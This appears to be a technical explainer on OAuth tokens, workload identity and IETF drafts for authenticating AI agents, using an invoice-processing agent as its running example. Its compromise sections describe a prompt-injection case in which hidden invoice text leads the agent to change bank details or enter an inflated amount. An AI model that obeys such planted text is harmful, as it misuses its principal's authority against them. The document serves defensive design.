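# OAuth identities for AI agents: binding tokens, rotating credentials, and detecting and revoking misuse

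## Tokens, agents and the ways an agent is compromised

OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets one program use a person's account on another service without learning the person's password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2012. Before that, users commonly gave the program their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program had to store the password, typically in clear text, and it had full access to the account. The user could end that access only by changing the password, which also ended access for every other program. A break-in at any one of those programs exposed everything the password protected. OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string that represents limited permission for a limited time.

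A successor, OAuth 2.1, is still a draft. The September 2026 version of *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) adds later security advice to the main text and drops features that had proved insecure, but keeps the same roles and tokens.

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the output through tools and services. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft in progress, describes a loop in which the program gives the model a context consisting of instructions, descriptions of the available tools and earlier results. The model's output selects a tool, the program calls it, and the result is added to the context for the next round. This repeats until the task ends.

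In OAuth, an AI agent is one more client application. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, takes the same view but notes that agents receive a different kind of input. Conventional software acts on button clicks and form fields, which make the user's intent plain, whereas an agent has to work out what somebody wants from forwarded e-mails, scans and voice recordings.

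### One request, from approval to mailbox

Suppose a company has an agent that reads supplier invoices from a mailbox and enters them into the accounting system. An accounts clerk sets it up, and it runs on a company server. OAuth defines four roles. The clerk is the resource owner, the party who can grant access. The agent is the client, the application that wants access. The company's login service is the authorization server, which issues tokens after checking who asks and what the clerk has approved. The mail service and the accounting system are both resource servers: each accepts tokens and decides whether to carry out a request. (Both here trust the same authorization server, which OAuth allows. Services from different suppliers often have one each.)

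The usual route to a token, which Hardt calls the authorization code grant, goes like this:

1. The agent's set-up page sends the clerk's browser to the authorization server, along with the agent's identifier and the access it wants: reading mail and creating bills.
2. The authorization server checks who the clerk is and shows the request. The agent never sees the clerk's password.
3. The clerk approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the agent with an authorization code, a single-use string that should last ten minutes at most.
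4. The agent sends the code straight to the authorization server and proves its own identity while doing so.
5. The authorization server returns an access token and, if its policy allows, a refresh token.
6. The agent asks the mail service for new messages and attaches the access token. The mail service checks the token and returns the messages.

Entering a bill works the same way, ideally with a second access token that only the accounting system accepts.

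Some time later the mail service rejects the token as expired. (Hardt's examples use a lifetime of one hour.) The agent then sends the refresh token to the authorization server, gets a new access token and carries on. The clerk takes no part in this and may be away.

The agent holds two kinds of credential, an access token and a refresh token. It sends the access token to a resource server with every request, which gives that token many chances to leak. It sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, so the refresh token is less likely to leak, but it is more valuable to an attacker.

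The grant is a record, kept by the authorization server, that this clerk approved this agent for these permissions. Hardt also uses "authorization grant" for what the client exchanges for tokens, such as the code in step 3. Lodderstedt, Low and Postnikov (2023), in *Grant Management for OAuth 2.0*, use "grant" for the recorded permissions, which is the sense that matters when someone wants to end an agent's access. They point out that OAuth has no explicit representation of this record, and that revoking a token does not necessarily revoke the grant behind it. A clerk who revokes the agent's tokens may therefore leave the approval in place, and the agent can reconnect to it later with a new authorization request.

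### What the resource server can read in a token

The agent is not supposed to read its access token. The resource server must determine what the token represents, and it can do so in two ways.

A self-contained token carries the information with it. The common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of named statements, or claims, with a signature. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, set out a standard list of claims so that servers from different suppliers could read each other's tokens. These six matter most here, with invented values for the invoice agent's mail token:

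| Claim | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| iss | the authorization server that issued the token | https://login.company.example |
| sub | the subject, normally the person whose authority the token carries | 48213 (the clerk's account) |
| client_id | the client that requested the token | invoice-agent |
| aud | the audience: the resource server that should accept it | https://mail.company.example |
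| scope | the kinds of access it permits | mail.read |
| exp | the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970 | 1796637600 (10:00 UTC on 7 December 2026) |

If no user stands behind the request, because the agent works on its own account, sub identifies the client instead.

When the mail service receives the token, it checks that the token is an access token and not some other kind of JWT, that iss matches the authorization server it trusts, that aud contains its own identifier, and that exp has not passed, allowing a few minutes for clock differences. It also verifies the signature with a key that the authorization server publishes, which fails if anyone has changed a claim.

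The mail service does all of this without calling the authorization server, which makes it quick. But it relies on information that was true when the authorization server signed the token, and none of the checks in Bertocci's list would reveal that someone has since revoked it. Anyone who holds a JWT can also read it, unless the authorization server encrypts it.

An opaque token is just a string that means nothing to the resource server, so the resource server has to ask. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, specified how. The mail service sends the string to the authorization server, together with credentials of its own so that strangers cannot use the same channel to test guessed tokens. If the token is good, the reply contains "active": true and usually much the same claims as a JWT. If it has expired, or someone has revoked it, the reply is "active": false and gives no reason.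 (Kasselman and colleagues remark that "introspection" means nearly the opposite of phoning another server, which is fair, but the name has stuck.)

Introspection requires an extra query. Resource servers can reduce queries by caching responses, but Richer warns that they then make decisions using information that may be out of date. A resource server can also combine the two methods by checking a JWT's signature itself and querying the authorization server to confirm that the token is active.

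### Two senses of binding

"Binding an agent's identity to a token" can mean two things, and what a thief can do with a copy of the token depends on which is meant.

They may mean that the token names the agent. The client_id claim is invoice-agent, the sub claim identifies the clerk, and the token's signature covers both claims. Kasselman and colleagues require resource servers to use both identifiers in access decisions. The accounting system can then record that the agent entered a bill on the clerk's behalf, and can apply stricter rules to the agent than to the clerk. However, South reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, as happens when someone gives the agent the clerk's own login. Naming the agent also doesn't protect against theft, because a stolen token still identifies invoice-agent as the client, whoever presents it.

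Binding a token to an agent can mean that the token works only with the agent's key. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it. A sender-constrained token works only with proof of a private key that the agent keeps and never sends, so a copy of the token is useless without the key. A later section covers how this proof works. The IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) recommends sender-constraining access tokens.

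However, the key does not identify the agent. One of the two methods works even for clients that cannot authenticate themselves, and the resource server can then verify only that the client presenting the token is the one that obtained it. A company can therefore have either the name or the key without the other, but the invoice agent needs both.

Refresh tokens have had a protection similar to key binding from the start. If a client has its own credentials, as the invoice agent does, Hardt requires it to authenticate whenever it uses a refresh token, so a thief needs those credentials as well as the token.

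### Four kinds of compromise

The IETF advice covers five types of attacker, from someone who runs a malicious website to someone who has obtained an access token. None of them takes over the client's own machine or persuades the client to misbehave, but both attacks are realistic against an agent. It helps to separate four cases, because a measure that stops one may do nothing about another.

The simplest compromise is a copied token. Suppose an engineer turns on detailed logging to diagnose a fault in the mail connection, and the log records whole requests, including the access token. A contractor who can read the logs copies the token into a script at home and reads the mailbox until the token expires. Kasselman and colleagues describe a similar leak through a log file or crash dump, and note that the thief might use the same token for a different request, such as raising the amount of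 a transaction or making an unrelated call. The damage depends on which token leaked. The accounting system should reject an access token whose audience is the mail service. A refresh token covers everything the clerk approved, and a thief who can also authenticate as the agent can keep using it to get new access tokens.

Machine takeover is harder to deal with. Suppose the library that the agent uses to open PDF attachments has a flaw, and an attacker emails a file that exploits it to run code on the agent's server. The attacker can then use the tokens and private key without copying them off the server, so the requests come from the usual address with valid proof of the key. According to the IETF advice, sender-constraining fails once an attacker has access to both token and key, and corrupted client software is one way this can happen. Keeping the key in a hardware module that signs but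 never releases it helps somewhat, because the attacker can't use the tokens after losing access to the module, but until then the attacker can still get the module to sign requests.

An attacker can steer an agent without breaking in, by putting instructions in text the agent reads. For example, an invoice may contain a line of white text on a white background, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the account number on file needs updating. The clerk sees an ordinary invoice, but the agent passes the full text to the language model, which may treat the line as an instruction. This attack is known as prompt injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, classes it as a way around authorization. It is a version of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with real authority uses it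 for someone who has none. One of the review's examples is an e-mail inbox, which the agent has permission to read and anyone can write to.

The request comes from the right agent with the right key, so if the token's scope covers supplier records, it passes every token check and the accounting system makes the change. Surapani and colleagues note that a valid token does not show that anyone authorized a particular action. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the model must never have access to credentials, so that no hidden instruction can get it to disclose them. This is good advice because it prevents a steered agent from leaking its token, but the program can still act on the model's output using tokens the model cannot access. A narrow scope protects better against this. If the agent's token permits only creating draft bills, an attacker cannot use it to change a bank account through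 hidden text.

The last way an agent is compromised is through a breach of its vendor. Many companies will buy such an agent as a service rather than run it themselves, and the vendor's systems then hold a refresh token for every customer. If the vendor has 500 customers and an attacker copies the token store, the attacker gains access to 500 mailboxes and 500 sets of accounting records, though none of the customers made a mistake. The Drift and Context.ai breaches, described in a later section, were of this kind. In the IETF advice, Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target because they carry the full access granted to a client. The vendor also holds the credentials that should stop a thief from using the tokens, and may well keep them on the same systems.

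The customer can't easily notice any of this because, in the arrangement Hardt describes for web applications, the tokens stay on the application's server, where the resource owner can't see them. Concentration does have one advantage. Hardt points out that disabling the client or changing its credentials blocks all the stolen refresh tokens at once, which is much faster than revoking them one by one. But disabling the client also stops the agent for every customer, and access tokens the thief already has can keep working until they expire.

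## Giving an agent its own identity

The invoice agent's tokens carry the name invoice-agent, which could mean the software product, the copy this company runs, or one run of that copy. If the agent uses the clerk's login instead, the logs show the clerk's name. Whoever sets up the agent has to choose, and the choice determines what an investigator can learn from the logs and how much else stops working when somebody revokes the agent's access.

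### What receives the identity

Suppose a supplier's bank details change at 02:14 one night, and the accounting system logs one identifier next to the change.

| The identifier stands for | What an investigator learns | What revoking it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The design: version 3 of the invoice agent | Which software acted, but not whose copy | Every copy of that version |
| The deployment: this company's invoice agent | Which agent acted, but not in which run | This agent only |
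| The run that began at 02:00 | Which run acted, and so which e-mails it had read | That run; the next gets a new identity |
| The clerk | Only that someone or something used the clerk's account | The agent and the clerk's own work |

The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group deals with the identity of running software. It defines a "workload" as software that runs for a particular purpose. The group's draft *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) lets an identifier stand for a whole service, one running instance or one exact piece of code, and leaves the choice to the organization that issues the identifier.

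An identity for the design helps when the fault is in the software. One of Rosomakho and Salowey's examples includes a hash of the code. The hash changes whenever the code does, so an administrator could block a faulty version and leave the others running. But every update creates a new identifier, and someone has to transfer the permissions to it.

Identifying each run separately gives the most detail, but it is hard to administer. Lombardo's *Assembly Required* notes that most agent instances run for seconds or minutes, so nobody could approve permissions for each one. Approval is difficult even for agents that last for months. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) says that the person who creates an agent on a hosted platform usually has no authority to issue credentials for the services it will use. In practice, nobody issues each agent its own credential, so all of a customer's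 agents share one and the services can't tell which agent did what.

The deployment is the best choice for the invoice agent's identity. That identity survives restarts, an administrator can disable it without affecting anything else, and the token identifies the clerk in a separate claim. Because runs share the identity, the log needs another value to distinguish them. Campbell, Salowey and colleagues (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Credentials*, warn that an identifier shared by several instances cannot distinguish them on its own, though an optional serial number on each credential can help.

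The choice is more complicated when an agent starts other agents. According to the IETF's minutes of a working group meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from the parent. If the invoice agent starts a sub-agent this way just to read PDF files, the sub-agent can also create bills, even though it is the part most exposed to hidden instructions. It would be safer to give the PDF reader its own identity, with no access to the accounting system.

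### Four ways to prove an identity

Anyone can type the words invoice-agent, so the agent also needs a credential. Companies use four kinds.

The quickest to arrange is the clerk's own login, which brings back the problems of password sharing that OAuth was designed to end.

A shared service account belongs to software instead of a person. Suppose the company has one called finance-automation, which a payroll export and a nightly report use. If the invoice agent uses it too, its bills appear under the same name as the other programs' activity. If someone steals the password, changing it interrupts all three programs.

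A static API key is a long string that a service issues once and accepts until somebody cancels it. Kasselman and colleagues object that such keys work for anyone who holds them, do not identify the caller, usually last a long time and are difficult to replace. But they are very common. IAMDevBox, in *IETF AIMS*, reports an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It found that 53% relied on static API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. The analysis counted published projects, many of which may have few users, so it does not measure the share of agent traffic that depends on static keys.

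The fourth option is a workload identity. The platform that runs the agent checks which program is running and gives it a short-lived credential, often one that expires within an hour, so nobody has to store a permanent secret in a configuration file. A company can still misuse this option by giving several agents the same identity, but it has less reason to because the platform does the work of issuing credentials.

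### How SPIFFE issues a workload identity

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes two parts. A central server signs identities, and a small program on every machine delivers them. SPIRE calls this small program an agent, which is unfortunate here, so "node helper" is used below. For the invoice agent, the process goes like this:

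1. An administrator creates a registration entry on the server. As SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* explains, an entry contains an identifier, one or more selectors (conditions the program must meet) and a parent ID. The invoice agent's identifier could be spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent. Its selectors could be a particular user account and the fingerprint of the software package it runs from. The parent ID determines which machine may obtain this identity.
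2. The node helper shows that it is on a legitimate machine. According to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, the server can check this through the cloud provider's records or a security chip, among other means. It then issues the helper an identity of its own. The server also sends the helper the entries for programs entitled to run on that machine.
3. The invoice agent starts and opens a local connection to the node helper. It presents no password or key. The operating system tells the helper which process is calling, as a technical guide by the security company Evertrust describes.
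4. The node helper looks up that process's user account and software package and compares them with the selectors.
5. If they match, the server signs a credential for the identifier, in the form of a certificate or a token.
6. The node helper keeps the credential and renews it before it expires. KubeDojo's *Module 4.8*, a tutorial, notes that the program doesn't have to restart for this.

A program that fetches its secrets from a store normally needs a first secret to open the store, and that one ends up in a file. In step 3, the operating system's information about the process replaces that first secret. The short lifetime limits what a thief gains. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* gives one hour as the default and points out that an attacker cannot use a stolen key after it expires.

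These checks establish which program is running, but an attacker can control that program. If an attacker takes over the machine, as in the PDF library example, the user account and software package are still correct, so the node helper keeps renewing the credential. Hidden text in an invoice also changes nothing that the helper checks. For riskier deployments, Kasselman and colleagues recommend considering several independent signals, such as hardware evidence and measurements of the software's integrity, before issuing or renewing a credential. The signals they list make it harder to pass off altered software as the agent, but none would reveal that the model had obeyed hidden text in an invoice.

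### The WIMSE identifier and the Workload Identity Token

A WIMSE identifier is a web-style address made up of a trust domain and a path. In wimse://company.example/finance/invoice-agent, the trust domain company.example identifies the organization whose rules apply, and the path /finance/invoice-agent identifies the workload. A SPIFFE identifier is one kind of WIMSE identifier.

Rosomakho and Salowey set rules for using these identifiers. A service has to compare the whole identifier, because another organization could also have a workload at /finance/invoice-agent. It should not treat all identifiers whose paths begin with /finance/ as equivalent unless a policy explicitly allows this. If it did, an agent added there later would receive permissions nobody had considered. Issuers should not reuse a retired agent's identifier for an unrelated agent, because the new agent could inherit the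 old one's permissions and investigators could confuse the two in the logs.

The identifier proves nothing until a credential ties it to a key. Campbell and colleagues define two such credentials, a certificate and a Workload Identity Token (WIT). A WIT is a JWT, like many access tokens, with different contents. The invoice agent's might contain:

| Claim | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| sub | the workload's identifier | wimse://company.example/finance/invoice-agent |
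| exp | the expiry time | 1796637600 (10:00 UTC on 7 December 2026) |
| cnf | the public key that belongs to the workload | a key in a standard format |
| jti | an optional serial number for this token | a random string |

The company's identity server signs the WIT. A service that receives the token reads the trust domain in the sub claim and checks the signature with keys it already holds for that domain. It must not fetch the keys from an address in the token, since an attacker could then set up an identity server and sign tokens for any name. The service also must not accept the WIT unless the agent proves that it holds the private key that matches the public key in cnf, for example with a short signed message called a Workload Proof Token.

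Campbell and colleagues suggest that a WIT last on the order of hours, and their example lasts one hour. They define no way to revoke a WIT and do not require services to check a list of revoked WITs, though a company may keep such a list as an extra precaution. If an administrator removes the invoice agent at 09:10 and its WIT expires at 10:00, anyone with the WIT and its key can use the agent's identity for another 50 minutes, unless services reject it sooner.

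The certificate form is ready to use now, while the token is newer. In the October 2026 version, Campbell and colleagues list the certificate as widely used in SPIFFE and in production at the companies Defakto Security and Teleport. They list the token as in beta in SPIFFE, in alpha at Defakto Security and at the research stage at Teleport.

A WIT identifies the agent, but only an access token grants it access. How the two should work together is still partly unsettled. In a review sent to the working group in June 2026, Yaron Sheffer, one of Brian Campbell's co-authors, asked when a workload identity is enough without OAuth and whether the sub claims in both tokens should match. Campbell's view, according to the July minutes, is that WIMSE is for use within a trust domain and OAuth outside it. The invoice agent needs both because it acts for a clerk and uses services that expect access tokens.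 It presents its workload credential to the authorization server to get an access token.

### What the IETF draft requires

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, combines these pieces into rules for AI agents. The July 2026 version has four requirements that bear on identity:

- Every agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier. It should remain stable for as long as the identity exists, because permissions and audit records depend on it. The draft does not settle whether "an agent" means a deployment or a run.
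- Every agent must have credentials tied to that identifier by cryptography, and each credential must have an explicit expiry time. The credentials should also be short-lived.
- When an agent authenticates to an authorization server, it uses these credentials and not a permanent client secret.
- The language model must not have access to any credentials, as mentioned earlier, including those that its tools and services may need.

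The draft calls static API keys an "antipattern" in a note but does not ban them. Because older systems may not accept the newer credentials, it also allows an agent to exchange its main credential for one that such a system accepts.

Sheffer pointed out that the June text covered issuing and renewing credentials but not withdrawing them. Sheffer suggested adding a third phase, even if it meant only that renewal ends when the agent stops, and wanted a retired agent's identifier to stay on record so investigators could look it up. The July version still describes two phases, initial issuance and renewal.

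The draft's premise is that agents are workloads and that existing standards will mostly do. Pieter Kasselman defended this at the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), an online meeting in June, arguing that AI is software and does not need everything invented afresh. In July several participants supported adopting the draft. One objected that it mixed up definitions, and another, identified as Pam, doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether an agent with only a client identifier and a secret is one. This is a fair question, since many agents run as scripts on somebody's laptop, with no platform to attest to their identity.

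The working group adopted the draft, and its IETF status page, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists draft-ietf-wimse-aims as the replacement. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's name for the set of functions it describes. The requirements may well change as the group works on it. The July version was also classed as informational, so even its firmest wording does not oblige a supplier to comply. The documents it builds on are unfinished too. The IETF's list of the group's documents, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, had seven entries in June 2026, all drafts.

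The US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on the identity of software and AI agents in February 2026. The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

### How an authorization server learns about an agent

Before it can issue a token to invoice-agent, the authorization server needs the agent's name to show the clerk on the approval page, an address where it may send the authorization code, and a way to check the agent's credentials. Supplying this information is called client registration in OAuth.

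In manual registration, an administrator enters these details and the authorization server assigns a client identifier. The advantage is that a person looks at each agent before it can request anything. Manual registration works well for an agent that uses one authorization server, such as the invoice agent, but it is impractical for an agent that may need a new tool, with a different authorization server, in the middle of a task.

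Dynamic registration automates the process. The agent sends its details to the authorization server, which returns a client identifier. The server relies on the sender to describe itself truthfully, so a stranger can register a client called "Invoice Agent" as easily as the real vendor can. If every installation registers itself, the server also accumulates thousands of records with no obvious way to tell which are still in use. Lombardo, who co-wrote the IETF draft, concludes that dynamic registration "was not the end goal" and considers a newer method, Client ID Metadata Documents, helpful.

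With this newer method, the client identifier is a web address, such as https://vendor.example/invoice-agent.json, where the vendor publishes a document with the agent's details. When the agent first asks for access, the authorization server downloads the document and uses it in place of a registration record, so the vendor and the server need no earlier contact.

The server can check the web address, since a stranger normally can't publish at vendor.example. An administrator can allow clients from that domain and refuse others. The address doesn't show that the agent is safe, and a clerk could still approve a client from a similar-looking domain. If the vendor publishes one document for all its customers, the client identifier refers to the agent's design rather than to one customer's copy, so blocking it blocks every customer's copy at that server. A company that runs its own copy can avoid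 this by publishing a separate document for its deployment.

These methods register the agent but don't give it a credential, so it still has to prove that it is the client it claims to be. It can do so with a signed JWT or a certificate, and the IETF is working on a standard way to use SPIFFE credentials as well.

### Agents on someone else's platform

All of this is easiest when the company runs the agent itself. Many companies will normally buy or rent their agents instead, and Sheffer points out in a review that such a company may be unable to check the agent's software, issue credentials to it or control when its identity ends.

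Carleton, who works at the AI company Anthropic, proposes that the vendor's platform vouch for its agents. Carleton describes the proposal as an early exploratory draft that does not represent Anthropic's position. A customer's administrator configures the authorization server once to trust the identity server that the platform runs for that customer. The authorization server fetches public keys, so no secret has to be shared. Anyone the customer permits can then create an agent on the platform. When the agent needs access, the platform signs a statement containing the agent's identifier and properties such as its group or role, and the authorization server exchanges the statement for an access token. The authorization server must accept a new agent if the statement comes from the trusted identity server.

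Permissions then depend on the agent's properties. For example, the accounting system might let any agent in the group "invoices" create draft bills. This removes the step that leads companies to share credentials, and the logs can still identify each agent. But an employee who can add an agent to that group can also give it access to the accounting system, so the company needs to control who can change group membership on the vendor's platform.

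To retire an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. Carleton's example statement lasts five minutes. If access tokens last an hour, an agent issued a statement just before retirement could keep its access for up to 65 minutes. The proposal forbids refresh tokens, so an attacker cannot copy any from the vendor's store. An attacker who controls the platform's signing keys could still impersonate its customers' agents. The proposal covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so it would not yet work for an invoice agent that acts for a clerk.

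Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake already let a customer's software authenticate with a workload identity instead of a static API key. This could replace the key that the invoice agent uses to call its language model, which is often the first permanent secret an agent receives. A chair of the working group noted in July that the three services work slightly differently. Carleton adds that each provider defines its own claims and policies, and that nobody has applied the approach between agent platforms and the business software their agents use. A company could therefore remove the static key for the model and still need one for its accounting system. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Amazon's AgentCore Identity are also identity services made for agents.

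### Keeping credentials away from the model

Sheffer had asked in June for the rule that keeps credentials away from the model. A company can follow it in two main ways. One is a vault, which stores credentials and releases one to the agent's program when the program needs to make a call. The program then leaves the credential out of the text it sends to the model. The other is a proxy, which keeps the credential from the program too. The proxy receives the agent's request, adds the token, forwards the request to the service, and returns the answer without the token.

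A vault may be enough for the invoice agent if its model can only choose from a fixed list of tools. It gives little protection if the model can run commands on the same machine, as it can in many coding agents. Such a model can read the program's files and settings, or request the credential from the vault. A proxy on a separate machine keeps the token out of the model's reach in both cases.

Bu (2026), who replied to Sheffer on the mailing list, argues for a component that can also refuse requests. On this view, the part of the agent that handles the model's text counts as untrusted. Keys, tokens and signing belong behind a separate component that accepts only narrow requests and applies its own policy to them. For the invoice agent, entering a bill would go as follows:

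1. The model's output asks for a new bill: supplier 1182, €4,310, due on 6 January.
2. The agent's program sends this to the proxy and authenticates with its workload identity.
3. The proxy checks that this agent may create draft bills, that supplier 1182 exists and that the amount is below €10,000.
4. The proxy adds the access token and sends the request to the accounting system.
5. The agent receives the number of the new bill.

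Suppose an invoice contains the hidden line about new bank details. The model sends a request to change the account number, and the proxy rejects it because the proxy's policy doesn't include that operation.

But suppose the hidden text contains an instruction to enter €9,400 for an invoice of €940. The supplier is real, the amount is below the limit and creating a bill is the agent's job, so the proxy forwards the request. It would also forward a bill whose description contains text copied from a confidential e-mail, and anyone who can view the bill could then read that text. A stricter proxy could compare each amount with the invoice, but if it used a language model to read the invoice, hidden text might mislead that model too. For this agent, having the clerk check the draft bills against the original invoices is probably simpler.

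The proxy also needs protection. The agent authenticates to it in step 2 because an attacker would not need the token if the proxy accepted requests from any program on the network. An attacker who has taken over the agent's server can pass that check and make any request the policy permits, but cannot copy the access token for use elsewhere. A proxy that serves fifty agents also holds all their tokens in one place, as a vendor's token store does.

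## Obtaining access tokens that name the agent

The invoice agent can now prove that it is invoice-agent, but the mail service and the accounting system still require an access token. The agent can get one in several ways, which differ in who approves the access and which names appear in the token.

| Situation | Method | Names in the token |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk approves the agent's access in a browser | Authorization code with PKCE | The clerk and the agent |
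| The agent works on its own account | Client credentials | The agent |
| A tool or another agent carries the request further | Token exchange | The clerk, the tool and possibly the agent |
| The service belongs to another company | Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | The clerk and the agent, under the identifiers the other company uses |
| Parts of one service pass a request along | Transaction token | Whoever started the request |

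### When the clerk delegates

The authorization code grant has a weak point: the code passes through the clerk's browser, where an attacker may be able to copy it. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE, pronounced "pixy") makes a copied code useless. With PKCE, the messages go as follows:

1. The agent generates a long random string, the code verifier, and keeps it. It also computes the string's SHA-256 hash, the code challenge.
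2. The agent includes the code challenge when it sends the clerk's browser to the authorization server.
3. When the clerk approves, the authorization server stores the challenge with the code it issues.
4. The agent sends the verifier along with the code, and authenticates with its workload credential.
5. The authorization server hashes the verifier and issues an access token only if the result matches the stored challenge.

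A thief who copies the code cannot work out the verifier, even from the challenge. PKCE is still needed when the agent has its own credential, because a thief without that credential could start a session with the real agent and plant the clerk's code in it. The agent would then redeem the code with its own credential and connect the thief's session to the clerk's mailbox. PKCE prevents this because the verifier from the thief's session doesn't match the challenge stored with the clerk's code. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) cites both interception and injection as reasons to require PKCE.

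Kasselman and colleagues recommend this grant whenever a user delegates to an agent. They also want the user to sign in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey, because everything the agent does later depends on that one approval.

### When the agent acts for itself

Suppose the invoice agent also runs a weekly check for duplicate bills, which nobody in particular asks for. No clerk is involved, so it uses the client credentials grant:

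1. The agent signs a short JWT with its private key. The JWT names invoice-agent as issuer and subject and the authorization server as audience, and it expires within minutes. Alternatively, the agent presents its certificate when it opens the connection.
2. It sends this proof to the authorization server and requests read access to bills.
3. The authorization server checks the proof and what an administrator has allowed invoice-agent to do, and returns an access token.

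Both sub and client_id now identify the agent. Kasselman and colleagues also allow a variant, the JWT authorization grant, in which the signed JWT is the grant and identifies the agent as its subject.

Using client credentials for the mailbox too would be a mistake, although they are convenient because nobody has to click anything. The agent's access would depend on what the administrator gave it, which might cover every mailbox in the company, and the log would not show which clerk the agent was working for.

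### Narrowing a token by scope and audience

When an agent requests a token, it can use the scope parameter to limit the kinds of access and the resource parameter to limit the token to the service where the agent will use it. The IETF standard *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707) defines the resource parameter. If the agent requests a token with resource=https://mail.company.example, the authorization server puts that address in the token's aud claim, and other services, such as the accounting system, should reject the token.

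The clerk only has to approve once, because the agent can list both services in the approval request and then ask for a separate token for each one.

Requesting a separate token for each service helps keep the agent from getting permissions it doesn't need. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) points out that a request with several scopes and several services asks for every scope at every service. Suppose a clerk's agent needs to read mail and create bills. If it makes one request for "read" and "create" at both the mail service and the accounting system, the token would also let it create mail and read the accounts. A thief could then use the token to send messages from the clerk's mailbox.

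Scopes are also coarse. A scope such as bills.draft separates drafts from final bills, but it can't restrict the agent to amounts up to €10,000 or to a particular supplier. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces the short scope names with structured details, which could include an amount. The accounting system has to interpret and enforce those details, so a company can't add this kind of limit on its own to software it buys.

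### When a tool calls another service

So far the agent has called the accounting system directly. Suppose it now goes through a bill-entry tool, a small service that receives a supplier number and an amount and creates the bill. The agent's token for the tool has https://bills.company.example as its audience, so the tool can't use it at the accounting system. It needs a new token, and it gets one by token exchange:

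1. The agent calls the tool and presents its access token, which identifies the clerk in sub and invoice-agent in client_id.
2. The tool sends that token to the authorization server as the subject_token, along with an actor_token that identifies the tool. It specifies the accounting system as the resource and bills.draft as the scope.
3. The authorization server authenticates the tool, checks both tokens and decides whether the tool may act for this clerk. The first token can contain a may_act claim that lists who is allowed to.
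4. The authorization server returns a new access token, often a very short-lived one. In one of Jones's examples it lasts a minute.
5. The tool presents the new token to the accounting system.

Jones distinguishes delegation, in which the new token shows that the tool is acting for the clerk, from impersonation, in which the accounting system cannot tell the tool from the clerk. If the tool sends no actor_token, only impersonation is possible. Even if it sends one, the authorization server may leave the actor out of the new token.

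The server should always authenticate the tool in step 3. Jones allows a server to skip this but warns that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for other tokens.

If the tool passed on the token it received, which would be simpler, the accounting system would have to accept tokens that the authorization server issued for the tool. Anyone who could call the tool could then use the same token to call the accounting system directly and avoid the tool's checks, such as a limit on the amount. The log would show the agent's request but not the tool's part in it. Kasselman and colleagues call this an antipattern because it makes theft more likely and helps an attacker move from one service to the next.

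### Reading a delegated token

Suppose the accounting system contains a bill for €9,400 where the invoice was for €940. The bill arrived at 09:02 on 7 December 2026, and the investigator decodes the token that came with it:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "48213",
  "aud": "https://accounting.company.example",
  "client_id": "bill-tool",
  "scope": "bills.draft",
  "iat": 1796634000,
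  "exp": 1796634300,
  "jti": "7c1e0b52",
  "act": {
    "sub": "bill-tool",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The sub claim identifies the clerk, who may not have done anything at 09:02. The outer level of the act claim identifies the current actor, the bill-entry tool, which sent the request. The inner level identifies an earlier actor, the invoice agent, which had called the tool. The token was issued at 09:00 (the iat claim), was valid for five minutes, and could be used only for draft bills in the accounting system. The investigator can use the serial number in jti to look for the matching entry in the authorization server's log.

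The token does not identify the run or the invoice, and it contains no amount. It would look the same if hidden text had steered the agent, so the investigator also needs the agent's log.

The client_id is now bill-tool because the tool requested this token, so only the inner act claim still names the invoice agent. The agent's first token had its name in client_id, and the authorization server has to copy that name into the inner act claim during the exchange. If the server doesn't, the accounting system's log shows only a clerk and a tool, and nobody can tell from the token that an AI agent was involved.

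Jones allows access decisions to depend only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so the accounting system can't refuse final bills because invoice-agent appears among them. The authorization server has to apply that restriction at the exchange by granting only bills.draft, while invoice-agent is still the client named in the token it is checking.

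Finally, the exchange doesn't link the two tokens. The first stays valid, and revoking it does not necessarily revoke the second.

### Transaction tokens inside a service

The accounting system may consist of many small programs. One receives the request, another checks the supplier, and another writes to the ledger. If they pass the access token along, it can leak from any of them.

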